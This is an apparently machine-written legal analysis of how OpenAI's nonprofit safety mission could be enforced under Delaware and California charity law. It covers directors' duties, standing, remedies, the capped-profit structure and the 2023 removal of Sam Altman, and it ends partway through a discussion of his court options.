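# Enforcing a Nonprofit Board's Safety Mission Against the Leadership of a Commercial AI Lab

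## What a charity's directors owe, and who can hold them to it

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, which has no owners and exists to serve a charitable purpose. The 2020 version of its certificate of incorporation, the founding document a corporation files with its state, gave that purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's board has a legal duty to this mission, and since 2019 the nonprofit has also controlled a company that takes investors' money and builds the models, which is now one of the most valuable businesses in the world.

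If this board believes the chief executive is endangering the mission, perhaps by releasing a model before the safety staff have finished testing it, the directors can dismiss the chief executive themselves. A court gets involved only if somebody contests the dismissal. But if the directors see the same warnings and prefer to let the company carry on, the law can help only if someone outside the board's majority can take them to court.

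A mission is legally enforceable only if the directors owe a duty, the person complaining has standing (the right to bring that particular claim), and the court can order something that changes how the organisation behaves. These requirements are separate, and a strong case on one does not make up for the lack of another.

### Duties that run to a purpose

A business corporation has stockholders, who elect its directors and share its profits. A nonprofit corporation may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to the people who run it or belong to it. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) compares this to a friend who raises money to save a library by cycling the length of Japan. She may deduct the costs of the trip, but the rest of the money belongs to the cause. Some nonprofits have members, whose main power is to elect the board. In nonprofits without members, the sitting directors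 choose their successors.

Directors of both kinds of corporation owe fiduciary duties, the duties of people who manage something on behalf of others. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before deciding. The duty of loyalty, according to Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, generally requires good faith and a reasonable belief that the director's actions serve the corporation and its residual claimants, who in a solvent business are the stockholders. A charity has no residual claimants, so its directors must owe their loyalty to someone or something else.

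In Delaware, a charity's directors owe their duty to its purpose. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which concerned a foundation that a wealthy businessman had endowed in 1931. By the 1970s his grandson Fred was its only member, although its certificate of incorporation required at least three. Fred and his three siblings were its directors. In 1984 Fred secretly made his wife and four children members. When the siblings found out in 1986, they passed a bylaw that would have replaced the new members with themselves, and Fred's side voted them off the board. The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined the case on behalf of the foundation's beneficiaries.

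The court held that the people in control of a charity owe it a "special duty" to further its purpose and look after its property. An act is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's powers, if it puts the charity's assets at risk or amounts to a "palpable and identifiable threat" to its purpose. Fred owed this duty to the foundation and owed no duty to his siblings.

The siblings still lost, because the court found no harm to the foundation and no personal profit for Fred. Under his management, the foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million and its annual giving from $200,000 to $8 million. Since the foundation had not been harmed, Fred could remove his siblings for any reason or none.

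This formula is probably weaker in practice against an AI lab than its wording suggests. In *Oberly*, a threat to the charity would have shown up in its accounts. Danger to OpenAI's mission depends on disputed forecasts about whether a given release makes a serious accident more likely, by how much, and whether holding back would only let a less careful competitor take the lead. A plaintiff would have to show that one side's forecast amounts to a palpable threat. A single structural transaction is easier to challenge than a gradual decline in safety practice, and OpenAI's critics used the test to challenge a transaction. In the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, AI researchers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees argued that a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company would violate the special duty and exceed the nonprofit's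 powers.

### The business judgment rule

Delaware law separates the standard of conduct, which is how directors ought to act, from the standard of review, which is how closely a court will examine what they did. The standard of review is much more lenient. By default, courts apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors were well informed, had no personal stake and acted in good faith. While the presumption holds, a judge does not ask whether the decision was wise. The usual justification is that judges are poor managers, and that directors who feared a lawsuit after every bad outcome would stop taking reasonable risks. *Oberly* extended the same deference to charities.

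The rule protects both a board that dismisses its chief executive over safety and a board that discusses the same evidence and keeps the chief executive, because a considered choice not to act is still a decision. Reasonable people could reach either conclusion, and the rule exists to keep courts out of such disagreements.

If a board never considered the question, there is no decision for the presumption to cover, but the plaintiff must still meet the test for bad faith. Under that test, which the Delaware Supreme Court repeated from an earlier case in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), directors breach the duty of loyalty when they fail to act "in the face of a known duty to act", which shows a conscious disregard for their responsibilities. Inattention alone is not enough. A plaintiff would want minutes or messages proving that the directors knew of a specific danger and ignored it, and directors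 will not have produced such records if the chief executive kept the danger from them.

Conflict of interest is the other main way around the presumption, as in *Oberly*. The foundation held a large block of stock in Alleghany, a company Fred chaired, and federal tax rules were forcing the foundation to sell it. In 1985 it swapped 1,118,826 Alleghany shares for 2,062,940 shares of American Express that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors had large personal holdings in Alleghany. The attorney general asked the court to apply trust law, which nearly forbids trustees to deal with themselves. The Delaware Supreme Court refused, reasoning that a founder who chooses a corporation over a trust also chooses the looser rules of corporate law. Under those rules, an independent committee could have approved the swap, but the foundation had no independent directors to form one. The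 directors therefore had to prove "entire fairness" in both the price and their handling of the deal, and the court found that they had done so.

A conflict therefore changes who has to prove what, but does not decide the case. Independence also means more than owning no stock. In *Schoon* the Delaware Supreme Court described an independent director as one who decides on the corporate merits of the question, free of "extraneous considerations or influences". A director who owns no shares may still fail that description by being unwilling to oppose the chief executive, though this is much harder to prove in court than a shareholding.

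### Who may sue

To have standing in Delaware, a plaintiff needs an interest in the dispute that differs from the general public's. The wider the group a charity exists to benefit, the harder it is for any one beneficiary to show such an interest, and when the charity's purpose is to benefit all of humanity, no beneficiary can. The common law's solution is to have the attorney general sue on the public's behalf.

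Delaware's attorney general complained in *Oberly* that this left beneficiaries dependent on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law clearly puts the burden on that official, and that an attorney general who does not challenge a conflicted transaction effectively ratifies it for the beneficiaries.

The obvious alternative enforcer is a dissenting director, who sees the documents and already has a duty to the mission. The main obstacle is the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Schoon*. Richard Schoon sat on the five-member board of Troy Corporation, a private company whose chief executive held enough stock to elect himself and three others. Schoon alleged that those three were beholden to the chief executive, who was entrenching himself at the company's expense. Schoon owned no stock, so he asked the court to let him bring a derivative suit,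 in which one person asserts a claim that belongs to the corporation because those in charge of it will not. Courts created derivative suits for stockholders, to prevent what they called a complete failure of justice. The Delaware Supreme Court declined to extend them to directors. It saw no such failure in this case, because the stockholder that had put Schoon on the board could sue and was already in court with Troy over other matters.

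That reasoning does not apply neatly to a charity, which *Schoon* did not discuss. A nonprofit without members has no friendly stockholder who could sue. The court also rejected the view that only the legislature could give directors standing, and noted that creditors of an insolvent company may sue derivatively because they are then the ones with an economic interest in it. A director of a memberless charity could use these points to argue for standing. The reply would be that the attorney general can sue, and that *Oberly* gave that office the job. Neither position is settled law, so a Delaware director with a complaint would be wise to take it to the attorney general as well.

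Directors who have lost their seats have somewhat more recourse. The siblings in *Oberly* could ask a court to review Fred's conduct, but only for harm to the foundation or private benefit to him.

California took the opposite course on directors in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), a California Supreme Court case in which three trustees of a charitable college sued the other 23. The college's articles committed it to osteopathic medicine, a branch that emphasizes the musculoskeletal system and manipulative therapy. The majority had resolved to seek accreditation as a conventional medical school and to drop "osteopathic" from the name. California's attorney general had reviewed the plan, concluded that it would not harm the public interest, and opposed the three trustees' right to sue.

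In *Holt*, the California Supreme Court let the three trustees go ahead with their suit. It reasoned that an attorney general has other work to do and may not learn of wrongdoing or grasp its effect. It added that trustees are few in number and already responsible for the charity, so their suits carry little risk of harassment. The court also held that the attorney general had applied the wrong test. A charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them, not for some other purpose that also benefits the public. On this view, an AI charity accused of abandoning safety could not defend itself by pointing to its grants for hospitals.

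Under California's *Corporations Code section 5142*, directors and officers are among those who may sue over a breach of charitable trust. The California Supreme Court's *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) lets directors continue such a suit after losing their seats. Debra Turner had sued her four fellow directors over a foundation's settlement of an inheritance dispute, and they left her off the board at the next election. Lower courts threw out her case because she was no longer a director. The Supreme Court reinstated it because otherwise directors could end any suit against them by removing the plaintiff.

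Section 5142 also allows suits by relators, private people whom the attorney general permits to sue in the state's name. The California Attorney General (2022) described the procedure in a brief supporting Turner. An applicant submits a sworn complaint, a statement of facts and an argument for suing in the name of the people, and the proposed defendants may object. If the attorney general agrees, the relator runs the case, but the attorney general supervises it and can order changes to the complaint, take over the litigation or dismiss it at any stage. Relators add private money and labour to public enforcement, but they cannot bring a case that the attorney general opposes.

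The same brief gives two reasons why the attorney general's office welcomes help. California had more than 100,000 registered charities in January 2021, and the office cannot investigate every allegation against them. Outside officials also lack a director's close knowledge of what happens inside a charity. OpenAI is unlikely to escape the office's notice, but the second reason fully applies to it.

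Donors' legal claims fall furthest short of what they might expect. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert to a for-profit. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, did get a claim based on his donations to trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that a judge had ruled he did not lose standing by giving through an intermediary.

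| Who | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes, as representative of the beneficiaries | Yes |
| The corporation | Yes, if its board decides to sue | Yes |
| Directors | Not derivatively in a stock company; untested for charities. Ousted directors may seek review of their removal | Yes, and they keep standing if they lose their seats after suing. Officers may sue too |
| Members | Probably: the Court of Chancery's rule on derivative suits covers "shareholders or members" | Yes, in the corporation's name and under conditions |
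| Donors | Doubtful without a contract | Only with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets |
| People with a special interest | Uncertain | Only with one of the same three interests |
| Relators | Uncertain | Yes, with the attorney general's permission and under that office's control |
| General public | No | No, except as relators |

### Delaware law or California law

OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware but headquartered in California. US courts generally follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs relations between a corporation and its directors. The duties of OpenAI's directors therefore depend mainly on Delaware law.

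California's attorney general still has a role, because the state's *Government Code section 12598* gives that office primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts in California and ensuring that charities comply with their articles. Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site, notes that California and Delaware both give their attorneys general jurisdiction over nonprofits that form or do business there. Not for Private Gain argued in its letter that either attorney general can enforce the special duty that OpenAI's directors owe under Delaware law.

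It is less clear whether private plaintiffs can sue under section 5142, which refers to "the corporation" and does not mention charities from other states. A director of OpenAI's nonprofit could argue that California has its own interest in policing charitable assets within its borders. The defendants would answer that a director's power to sue for the corporation is an internal affair, and that the section belongs to a code for California's own nonprofits.

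In a case about OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California used section 5142 to test Musk's standing (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). In a footnote, reproduced in the online post *A judge has ruled that on the merits Musk is probably correct*, she treats an interest in OpenAI's assets as his only possible basis for suing. The ruling is preliminary and concerns a donor, so it offers weak support to a director who wants to rely on the section's list.

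The two states also differ on which substantive rules govern charitable corporations. Under *Holt*, the rules for charitable trusts ordinarily apply, whereas *Oberly* applies corporate law and treats a gift to a charitable corporation as an outright gift for its corporate purposes. The trust rules are much more favorable to a plaintiff challenging a deal in which directors have a conflict of interest.

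### What a court can order

In *Oberly*, the Delaware Supreme Court also found a breach that went without a remedy. It agreed that Fred had violated the foundation's certificate by leaving it short of members for eleven years, and said that a timely suit to make him appoint more would have succeeded. But he had filled the places with his own family before anyone sued, so the claim was moot.

Delay is especially dangerous when the harm is a product release or a change of direction. The trustees in *Holt* won only the right to continue their case, three years after the majority's first resolution, and by then the college had changed its name. California's *Government Code section 12596* gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue, so the office at least has time to prepare. Musk's claims failed because he had waited too long, according to Law Commentary's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon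 Musk Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

Damages do little for a safety mission, since paying the nonprofit does not recall a model. Changing the people in charge might do more. In *Oberly*, Delaware's attorney general asked for enough independent directors to end the family's control, but the request failed because the court found the share swap fair. The California Supreme Court explained in *Turner* that a California court may remove a charity's director for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of certain duties, and may bar that person from re-election for a time. This power covers only board seats, so a chief executive who lost one could keep the job unless the remaining directors chose otherwise.

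Undoing a transaction is harder still once outsiders have put money in. Under section 5142, a court may cancel a contract or block its performance only if every party to the contract is before the court, no party has paid value in good faith without actual notice of the charitable restriction, and the order would be equitable. OpenAI's investors would struggle to claim they had no notice, because when OpenAI took its first outside capital in 2019, it announced that all investors sign agreements putting its obligation to its Charter, a public statement of principles, ahead of their financial stake. A judge could still find it inequitable to unwind a deal after the company had spent the money on data centres and staff.

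## 2015 to 2023: how OpenAI's mission was written into its legal documents

OpenAI wrote its mission, in varying words, into its certificate of incorporation, a public Charter, its annual tax returns and the agreements that investors signed in 2019. These documents bind different people, and the most specific promise about safety is in the Charter, which has the least legal force of its own.

### The certificate and the bylaws

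OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity registry, includes the original certificate of incorporation of December 8, 2015. Under the certificate's purpose clause, the nonprofit was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" and would seek to open-source the results "when applicable". The clause did not mention AGI. The certificate also ruled out private gain, irrevocably dedicated the nonprofit's property to its charitable purposes and authorized no stock.

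The phrase about AGI benefiting all of humanity appears in the version of April 23, 2020, which *Not for Private Gain* cites. By then OpenAI had set up a company to take investors' money. In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) still quoted the older 2015 clause as the nonprofit's purpose, citing a copy on file with California's registry. The change in wording could matter for early donations under the California rule in *Holt*, because the first donors gave to a nonprofit that intended to open-source its technology.

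The certificate binds the nonprofit and its directors, and the special duty in *Oberly* attaches to it. The bylaws, in force from January 2016, allowed for one to seven directors and made the directors the only members, with the exclusive right to elect and remove directors and to amend the bylaws. The board therefore chose its own successors, and no stockholder or outside member had authority over it. Fortune (2019) reported, however, that Microsoft, which had just invested $1 billion, was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it up.

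The nonprofit has no members under its certificate, but its bylaws make every director a member. Delaware's rule on derivative suits covers members, so a dissenting director might use this inconsistency to claim standing as a member and try to avoid the obstacle in *Schoon*. The defendants would reply that a bylaw cannot override the certificate.

### The Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and committed to doing the research required to make AGI safe. It also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

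The most unusual promise was that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

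This commitment to stop and assist is more definite than anything in the certificate because it includes a probability and a time limit, but it would still be very hard to enforce. OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to AGI, so a board that wanted to keep competing could conclude that no rival qualified. Not for Private Gain urged the attorneys general in 2025 to ask whether OpenAI considered any competitor to be aligned with its mission. The Charter also gives a board a reason to keep competing, through its principle that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

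A statement on a website does not create a right to sue, and the Charter's sentence about fiduciary duty roughly describes what charity law already required of the nonprofit's directors. The Charter gained legal weight when other documents referred to it, first the company's agreements with investors and later the 2025 restructuring agreements. However, Not for Private Gain was still asking in September 2026 how OpenAI would carry out the promise to stop and assist.

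### The capped-profit company

By 2018 the board had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI needed, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general. The lawyers wrote that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. The nonprofit raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not for Private Gain, while OpenAI expected to spend billions.

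In March 2019 OpenAI therefore created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, in which limited partners invest money and a general partner runs the business. The general partner was a small company that the nonprofit wholly owned. This company later also managed another subsidiary, a limited liability company (LLC) in which Microsoft held a minority stake. Aprill and colleagues inferred from a tax return that the nonprofit's ownership interest was 50 percent or less. The nonprofit's control came from its right to manage, which the agreements gave it however small its share became.

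Tax law gave the nonprofit another reason to keep that right. Aprill and colleagues cite *St. David's*, a federal appeals court decision about a hospital charity. Under that decision, a charity that enters a partnership with a business is presumed to be furthering its charitable purpose if it retains control. Without control, OpenAI's nonprofit would have had a harder time defending its tax exemption.

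OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. In TechCrunch's example, a $10 million investment would reach the cap after returning $1 billion. Later investors were to have lower caps, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. This arrangement reserved a vast sum for the public if AGI proved as lucrative as OpenAI hoped. But it did little to restrain the company before then, because an investor far below the cap wants profits as much as any other investor does.

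OpenAI also tried to limit conflicts of interest. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership, and directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

When OpenAI announced the partnership, it described the company's primary fiduciary obligation as advancing the aims of the Charter. OpenAI put a similar term at the front of the papers that investors and employees signed. A late example is OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a holding entity whose members included employees. Its first page, under the heading "IMPORTANT", gives the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity", and states that the duty to this mission and to the Charter's principles takes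 "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". It also states that the company may never make a profit and is free to reinvest all its cash in research. The operating agreement of the LLC in which Microsoft invested, which Aprill and colleagues quote, added that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI.

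This contract term binds the people who signed it, and it mainly protects the board against claims by investors. Delaware allows partnerships and LLCs to reduce or remove the fiduciary duties that managers would otherwise owe investors. If an investor had sued because the board held back a profitable model, the board could have cited the notice on the first page in its defense. The term is much less useful for forcing the company to put safety first. The public did not sign it, the investors had money to lose by enforcing it, and the nonprofit could enforce it only if its own board wanted to.

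Employees were the signatories most likely to care about a breach, but the Aestas agreement discouraged them from suing. A member who left had to sign a general release of claims against the company within 60 days or lose all of their units, which were shares in its profits.

There is also a dispute over what the nonprofit's charitable assets are. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) argued that a charity operating in California holds all its assets in charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyers replied that, even if that were true, the nonprofit's assets were mainly its financial interests in the company, which it had received in 2019 at an independently assessed fair value in exchange for what it transferred. If they are right, the charitable restriction applies to what the nonprofit does with those interests, and applies to the models only through the board's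 control of the company.

### Whether the mission includes safety

The central phrase of OpenAI's certificate mentions only benefit, although people often describe the directors as having a duty to *safe* AGI. The word "safe" appears in the Charter and the investor agreements. OpenAI's tax returns, which must briefly describe the charity's mission, have done so both with and without a reference to safety. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns year by year.

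| Return covering | Wording on safety | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | |
| 2018 and 2019 | Unchanged | Drops the wish to share plans openly |
| 2020 | Unchanged | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | OpenAI will now build the technology itself |
| 2022 and 2023 | Adds that the AI "safely benefits humanity" | |
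| 2024 | None | Drops "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |

Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the last change when the return became public in November 2025. He linked it to OpenAI's transformation into a business increasingly focused on profits. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as saying that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions it. It also quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words had changed "to serve the same goal".

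The deletion probably changed little in law. The 2024 return adopted the phrase that had been in the certificate since 2020. The tax authorities may consult a mission statement when they review a charity's tax exemption, as Willison points out, but a court deciding what the directors owe would start from the certificate. A plaintiff could still use the older returns as evidence of what OpenAI meant by the certificate's wording.

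How much that evidence counts depends on the state. Courts in Delaware and California read a certificate much as they read a contract. According to *Not for Private Gain*, Delaware judges apply the plain meaning and look at outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous, while California judges will consider such evidence if the words could reasonably have the meaning it supports. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, says simply that both states permit outside evidence. For a case under Delaware law, it is safer to rely on the narrower account in *Not for Private Gain*, under which a plaintiff would first have to persuade the judge that "benefits all of humanity" is ambiguous.

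There is a good argument that the mission need not mention safety separately. AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity, and "ensuring" a benefit presumably includes guarding against the obvious ways of losing it. OpenAI's statements support this reading. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that each director must further the mission of "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial". Its lawyers' letter of 2025 described the mission as "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) described the mission as one to be pursued "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they deal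 with safety and security, which would make little sense if the mission did not include safety.

The opposing argument is that the purpose is too broad for a court to find a breach. Frazier observes that such a broad mission could presumably cover any number of activities, investments and structures. In their letter, for example, the lawyers presented free access to ChatGPT, employees' financial stakes and the effort to keep up with richer competitors as ways of advancing the mission. Even people who read safety into the mission want more detail, and an article in Tech Policy Press urged OpenAI to define, in the company's own certificate, what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone.

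These arguments are compatible. A court would probably accept that safety is part of the purpose but struggle to say how much safety the purpose requires. Not for Private Gain accused OpenAI of rushing safety tests to meet a release date and of breaking a promise to give its AGI safety team 20% of its computing resources. Even if both accusations are true, the directors could answer that an earlier release kept OpenAI ahead of less careful developers, and the business judgment rule would normally protect them. The trustees in *Holt* had an easier task because the college of osteopathy was clearly giving up osteopathy.

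### The power to dismiss the chief executive

Because a court had so little to measure, the mission depended on the board's willingness to act. Part-time directors could not supervise each training run, and their practical control over the company came from their power to replace the person running it. Under the 2016 bylaws, the nonprofit's president was its chief executive, presided at board meetings and managed the business subject to the board's control. Officers served "at the pleasure of the Board", which could remove them with or without cause. By 2023 Altman was both chief executive and a director.

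A majority of the directors, acting as members, could remove a director by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice. To dismiss an officer, the board had to vote at a meeting, normally called at least 48 hours ahead, or obtain the written consent of every director. A majority that wanted to dismiss the chief executive could therefore remove that person from the board first, and the remaining directors could then dismiss them by written consent if they all agreed.

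A chief executive with a majority could use the same rules against a critic. The critic would lose their seat as a director and their membership at once, and with them the best arguments for standing in Delaware. In California, under *Turner*, the critic could continue a lawsuit only if they had filed it before the vote.

This power could protect the mission only if the directors knew when to use it. The bylaws gave each director the right to inspect the nonprofit's books and protected directors who relied in good faith on reports from officers, but did not list reporting to the board among the president's duties. Not for Private Gain's 2025 letter asked that the board have its own staff and budget, regular updates on activities that might conflict with the mission, and prompt answers from management.

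The company also had to be able to continue under a different chief executive. Aprill and colleagues warned that even the most careful structure is useless unless the directors fulfil their duties. But directors who did so, as some believed they were doing in November 2023, still needed researchers and computers. Microsoft supplied the supercomputers, and the researchers held financial stakes whose value depended on the company's commercial success. The researchers had agreed in writing that the mission came before those stakes, but no agreement could oblige them to stay after the board dismissed a chief executive they wanted to keep.

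## November 2023: the dismissal of Sam Altman and who could have challenged it

OpenAI's nonprofit board had nine members in January 2023, but three had left by the end of July, according to AIPressRoom. Reid Hoffman, an investor, left in January and later cited possible conflicts with his other AI investments. Shivon Zilis, a long-time associate of Elon Musk, resigned in March, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in July to run for US president.

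Three of the six remaining directors were insiders. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president of the company and chair of the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. A majority required four directors, so the outsiders needed an insider's support to dismiss Altman.

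### Five days

Sutskever joined the three independent directors. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* (2025), taken for Musk's lawsuit, he confirmed that he had sent a 52-page memo only to them and not to the whole board. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that on November 16, 2023, the four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

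The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave both his job and the board, which accused him of not being consistently candid with it. The four also removed Brockman as chair and from the board. They wanted him to stay as an employee, but he resigned as soon as he heard the news.

Fortune (2023) reported that by Saturday angry investors were campaigning for Altman's return. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft. Within days, more than 750 of them had signed a letter threatening to leave.

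On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to take Altman and Brockman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Technology executive Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him, and CNBC introduced them both in *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board*. Altman did not return to the board until March 2024.

### Removing an officer and removing a director

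Altman and Brockman were each both a director and an officer, and Delaware law has separate rules for the two roles. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the bylaws or the board set officers' terms, and OpenAI's officers served at the board's pleasure. The same rule probably applies to the chair, because a Delaware court has described the chairman of a charity's board as an officer.

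Stockholders can remove directors of a business corporation, and members can remove directors of a nonprofit. OpenAI's directors were its only members, so any four of the six could remove a director by written consent. Dismissing Altman as chief executive without a meeting required all six directors' signatures, including his own, so he could have blocked it by refusing to sign.

The four could have held a meeting, since any two directors could call one on 48 hours' notice and four directors made a quorum. But they would have had to invite Altman and Brockman, who would then have had two days to lobby the others.

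The four other directors could also have acted without a meeting by first removing Altman and Brockman from the board, since their four signatures would then have been unanimous. The Delaware Code allows a director to sign a consent that takes effect up to 60 days later, provided the signer is still a director at that point. The four could therefore have signed Altman's dismissal on Thursday and had it take effect on Friday, after he and Brockman had lost their seats.

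It is unclear whether the four directors acted at a meeting or by signing a document. Fan and Nguyen, writing in a Harvard law journal, describe a meeting that Brockman did not attend, and Fortune (2023) reported that he had not known it would take place. Field's account, which draws on trial exhibits, mentions a signed document. Fortune also reported that Brockman lost his seat shortly after Altman's dismissal. If that was the legal order of events and there was no valid meeting, Brockman was still a director when the document took effect, and it lacked one required signature. The four could have fixed this in minutes by signing again.

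The bylaws of January 2016 also may not match those in force in November 2023. They allowed at most seven directors, and OpenAI had nine in early 2023, so it had probably amended at least that provision by then. In a dispute, a court would have started with the version then in force.

Another difficulty is that the nonprofit has no members under its original certificate of incorporation. Unless OpenAI dropped this clause when it amended the certificate in 2020, Altman could have argued that the bylaws could not validly create members, and that nobody had the power to remove him as a director. The bylaws let the board remove directors only where the certificate permits it, and the original certificate does not.

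This argument would have been dangerous for Altman too. The members also elect the directors, so if the nonprofit had no members, nobody had properly elected any director since the first ones. A court would probably have tried to avoid that result, most simply by accepting that the directors were the members.

### What notice the other directors were owed

If the four did hold a meeting, they owed Altman and Brockman 48 hours' notice of its date, place and time, though the 2016 bylaws did not require them to state its purpose. A director who attends without objecting at the start waives the right to notice. Altman may therefore have lost the right to complain about inadequate notice by joining the meeting, but Brockman, who was absent, would still have had it.

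Delaware judges can also set aside a board decision that followed the bylaws but treated a director unfairly. The leading decision on such a complaint by a chief executive is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (2014). Eldon Klaassen had run Allegro since its founding in 1984 and owned most of its stock. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *Klaassen v. Allegro Dev. Corp*, the company began missing its financial projections in 2007 and had a disastrous end to 2011. On November 1, 2012, the other directors dismissed Klaassen at a regular board meeting, and one of them became interim chief executive.

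Klaassen stayed on the board and at first behaved as if he accepted the change. He helped his successor take over and negotiated a consulting agreement, according to Midpage, a legal database. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb recounts that he also agreed to join the board's audit and compensation committees, and didn't write to the company that his removal was invalid until mid-2013.

Klaassen argued that the directors should have warned him and had instead deceived him. The court did not decide whether they had deceived him. Justice Jacobs wrote that such a claim, if it exists at all, is equitable, meaning that it rests on fairness rather than the breach of a written rule. The dismissal was therefore at most voidable. Unlike a void act, which has no legal effect, a voidable act stands unless somebody challenges it in time, and the corporation can cure the defect. Klaassen lost because he had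 gone along with his removal for months.

Altman's circumstances were closer to those in *Ghatty v. Mudili*, which Vice Chancellor Will decided in 2025. Three of the five directors of a small consulting company arranged its first board meeting. The agenda covered financial controls and proposed a bigger role for one of the other two directors, Alireza Naderi. The two sides then quarrelled by email, and Naderi and his ally stayed away from the meeting. The three voted to remove both of them as officers.

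The notice had satisfied the bylaws, but the judge found it misleading and ruled that both officers still held their posts. This was consistent with *Klaassen*, which had excused boards from giving advance notice of the agenda only for regular meetings, because this was a special meeting. The three directors also argued that proper notice would have made no difference because they had the votes. The judge disagreed because it would have let the two officers consult a lawyer, prepare a response and try to persuade their colleagues.

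*Ghatty* came two years after Altman's dismissal, but it relied on a 2016 order in which the Delaware Supreme Court had already disapproved of "Pearl Harbor-like plans" among directors. If the four dismissed Altman at a special meeting, the secret memo and Brockman's exclusion would have been strong evidence that they had planned an ambush. The chance to persuade a colleague also mattered a great deal at OpenAI because the four, like the three in *Ghatty*, needed every one of their votes. Sutskever changed sides within days, and if he had done so before the vote, Altman and Brockman would have kept their seats.

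The four could have argued that warning a chief executive they suspected of manipulating the board would have defeated the purpose of the vote, but judges have shown little sympathy for that kind of reasoning. Their better answer was that they had acted by written consent as members, which the bylaws expressly allowed "without prior notice". There was no meeting and so no misleading agenda, and once Altman was off the board he had no right to take part in its decision about his job. A judge might still have objected that the members and the directors were the same people, and that the four had acted as members only to keep the other two from finding out. *Klaassen* and *Ghatty* both concern meetings, so neither settles the point.

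### Altman's options in court

The natural lawsuit for Altman would have been one under section 225 of Delaware's corporation law. Section 225 lets any stockholder or director, or any officer whose post is in dispute, ask the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, to decide who validly holds office. The court can rule on any election, appointment, removal or resignation, and can order a new election if the last one was invalid.

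The closest precedent involving a charity is a 2014 ruling, which the law firm Potter Anderson summarizes in *Bishop Gassis v. Corkery*. Macram Max Gassis, a Catholic bishop, was the chairman and public face of the Sudan Relief Fund. He and his supporters on the board attributed their split with the other directors to disagreements over how to allocate donations. The others complained about personality conflicts and unexplained spending, and said the bishop treated the fund as his own property. In August 2013 they voted him off the board, and he sued under section 225.

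He lost on every point. The bylaws allowed removal without cause, so the majority did not have to prove its complaints. The court held that a charity's directors owe their duties to its beneficiaries, not to each other, and it applied the business judgment rule because the majority had acted in what it saw as the fund's interest. It also held that three directors whose election was in doubt had been directors in fact, so their votes were valid.

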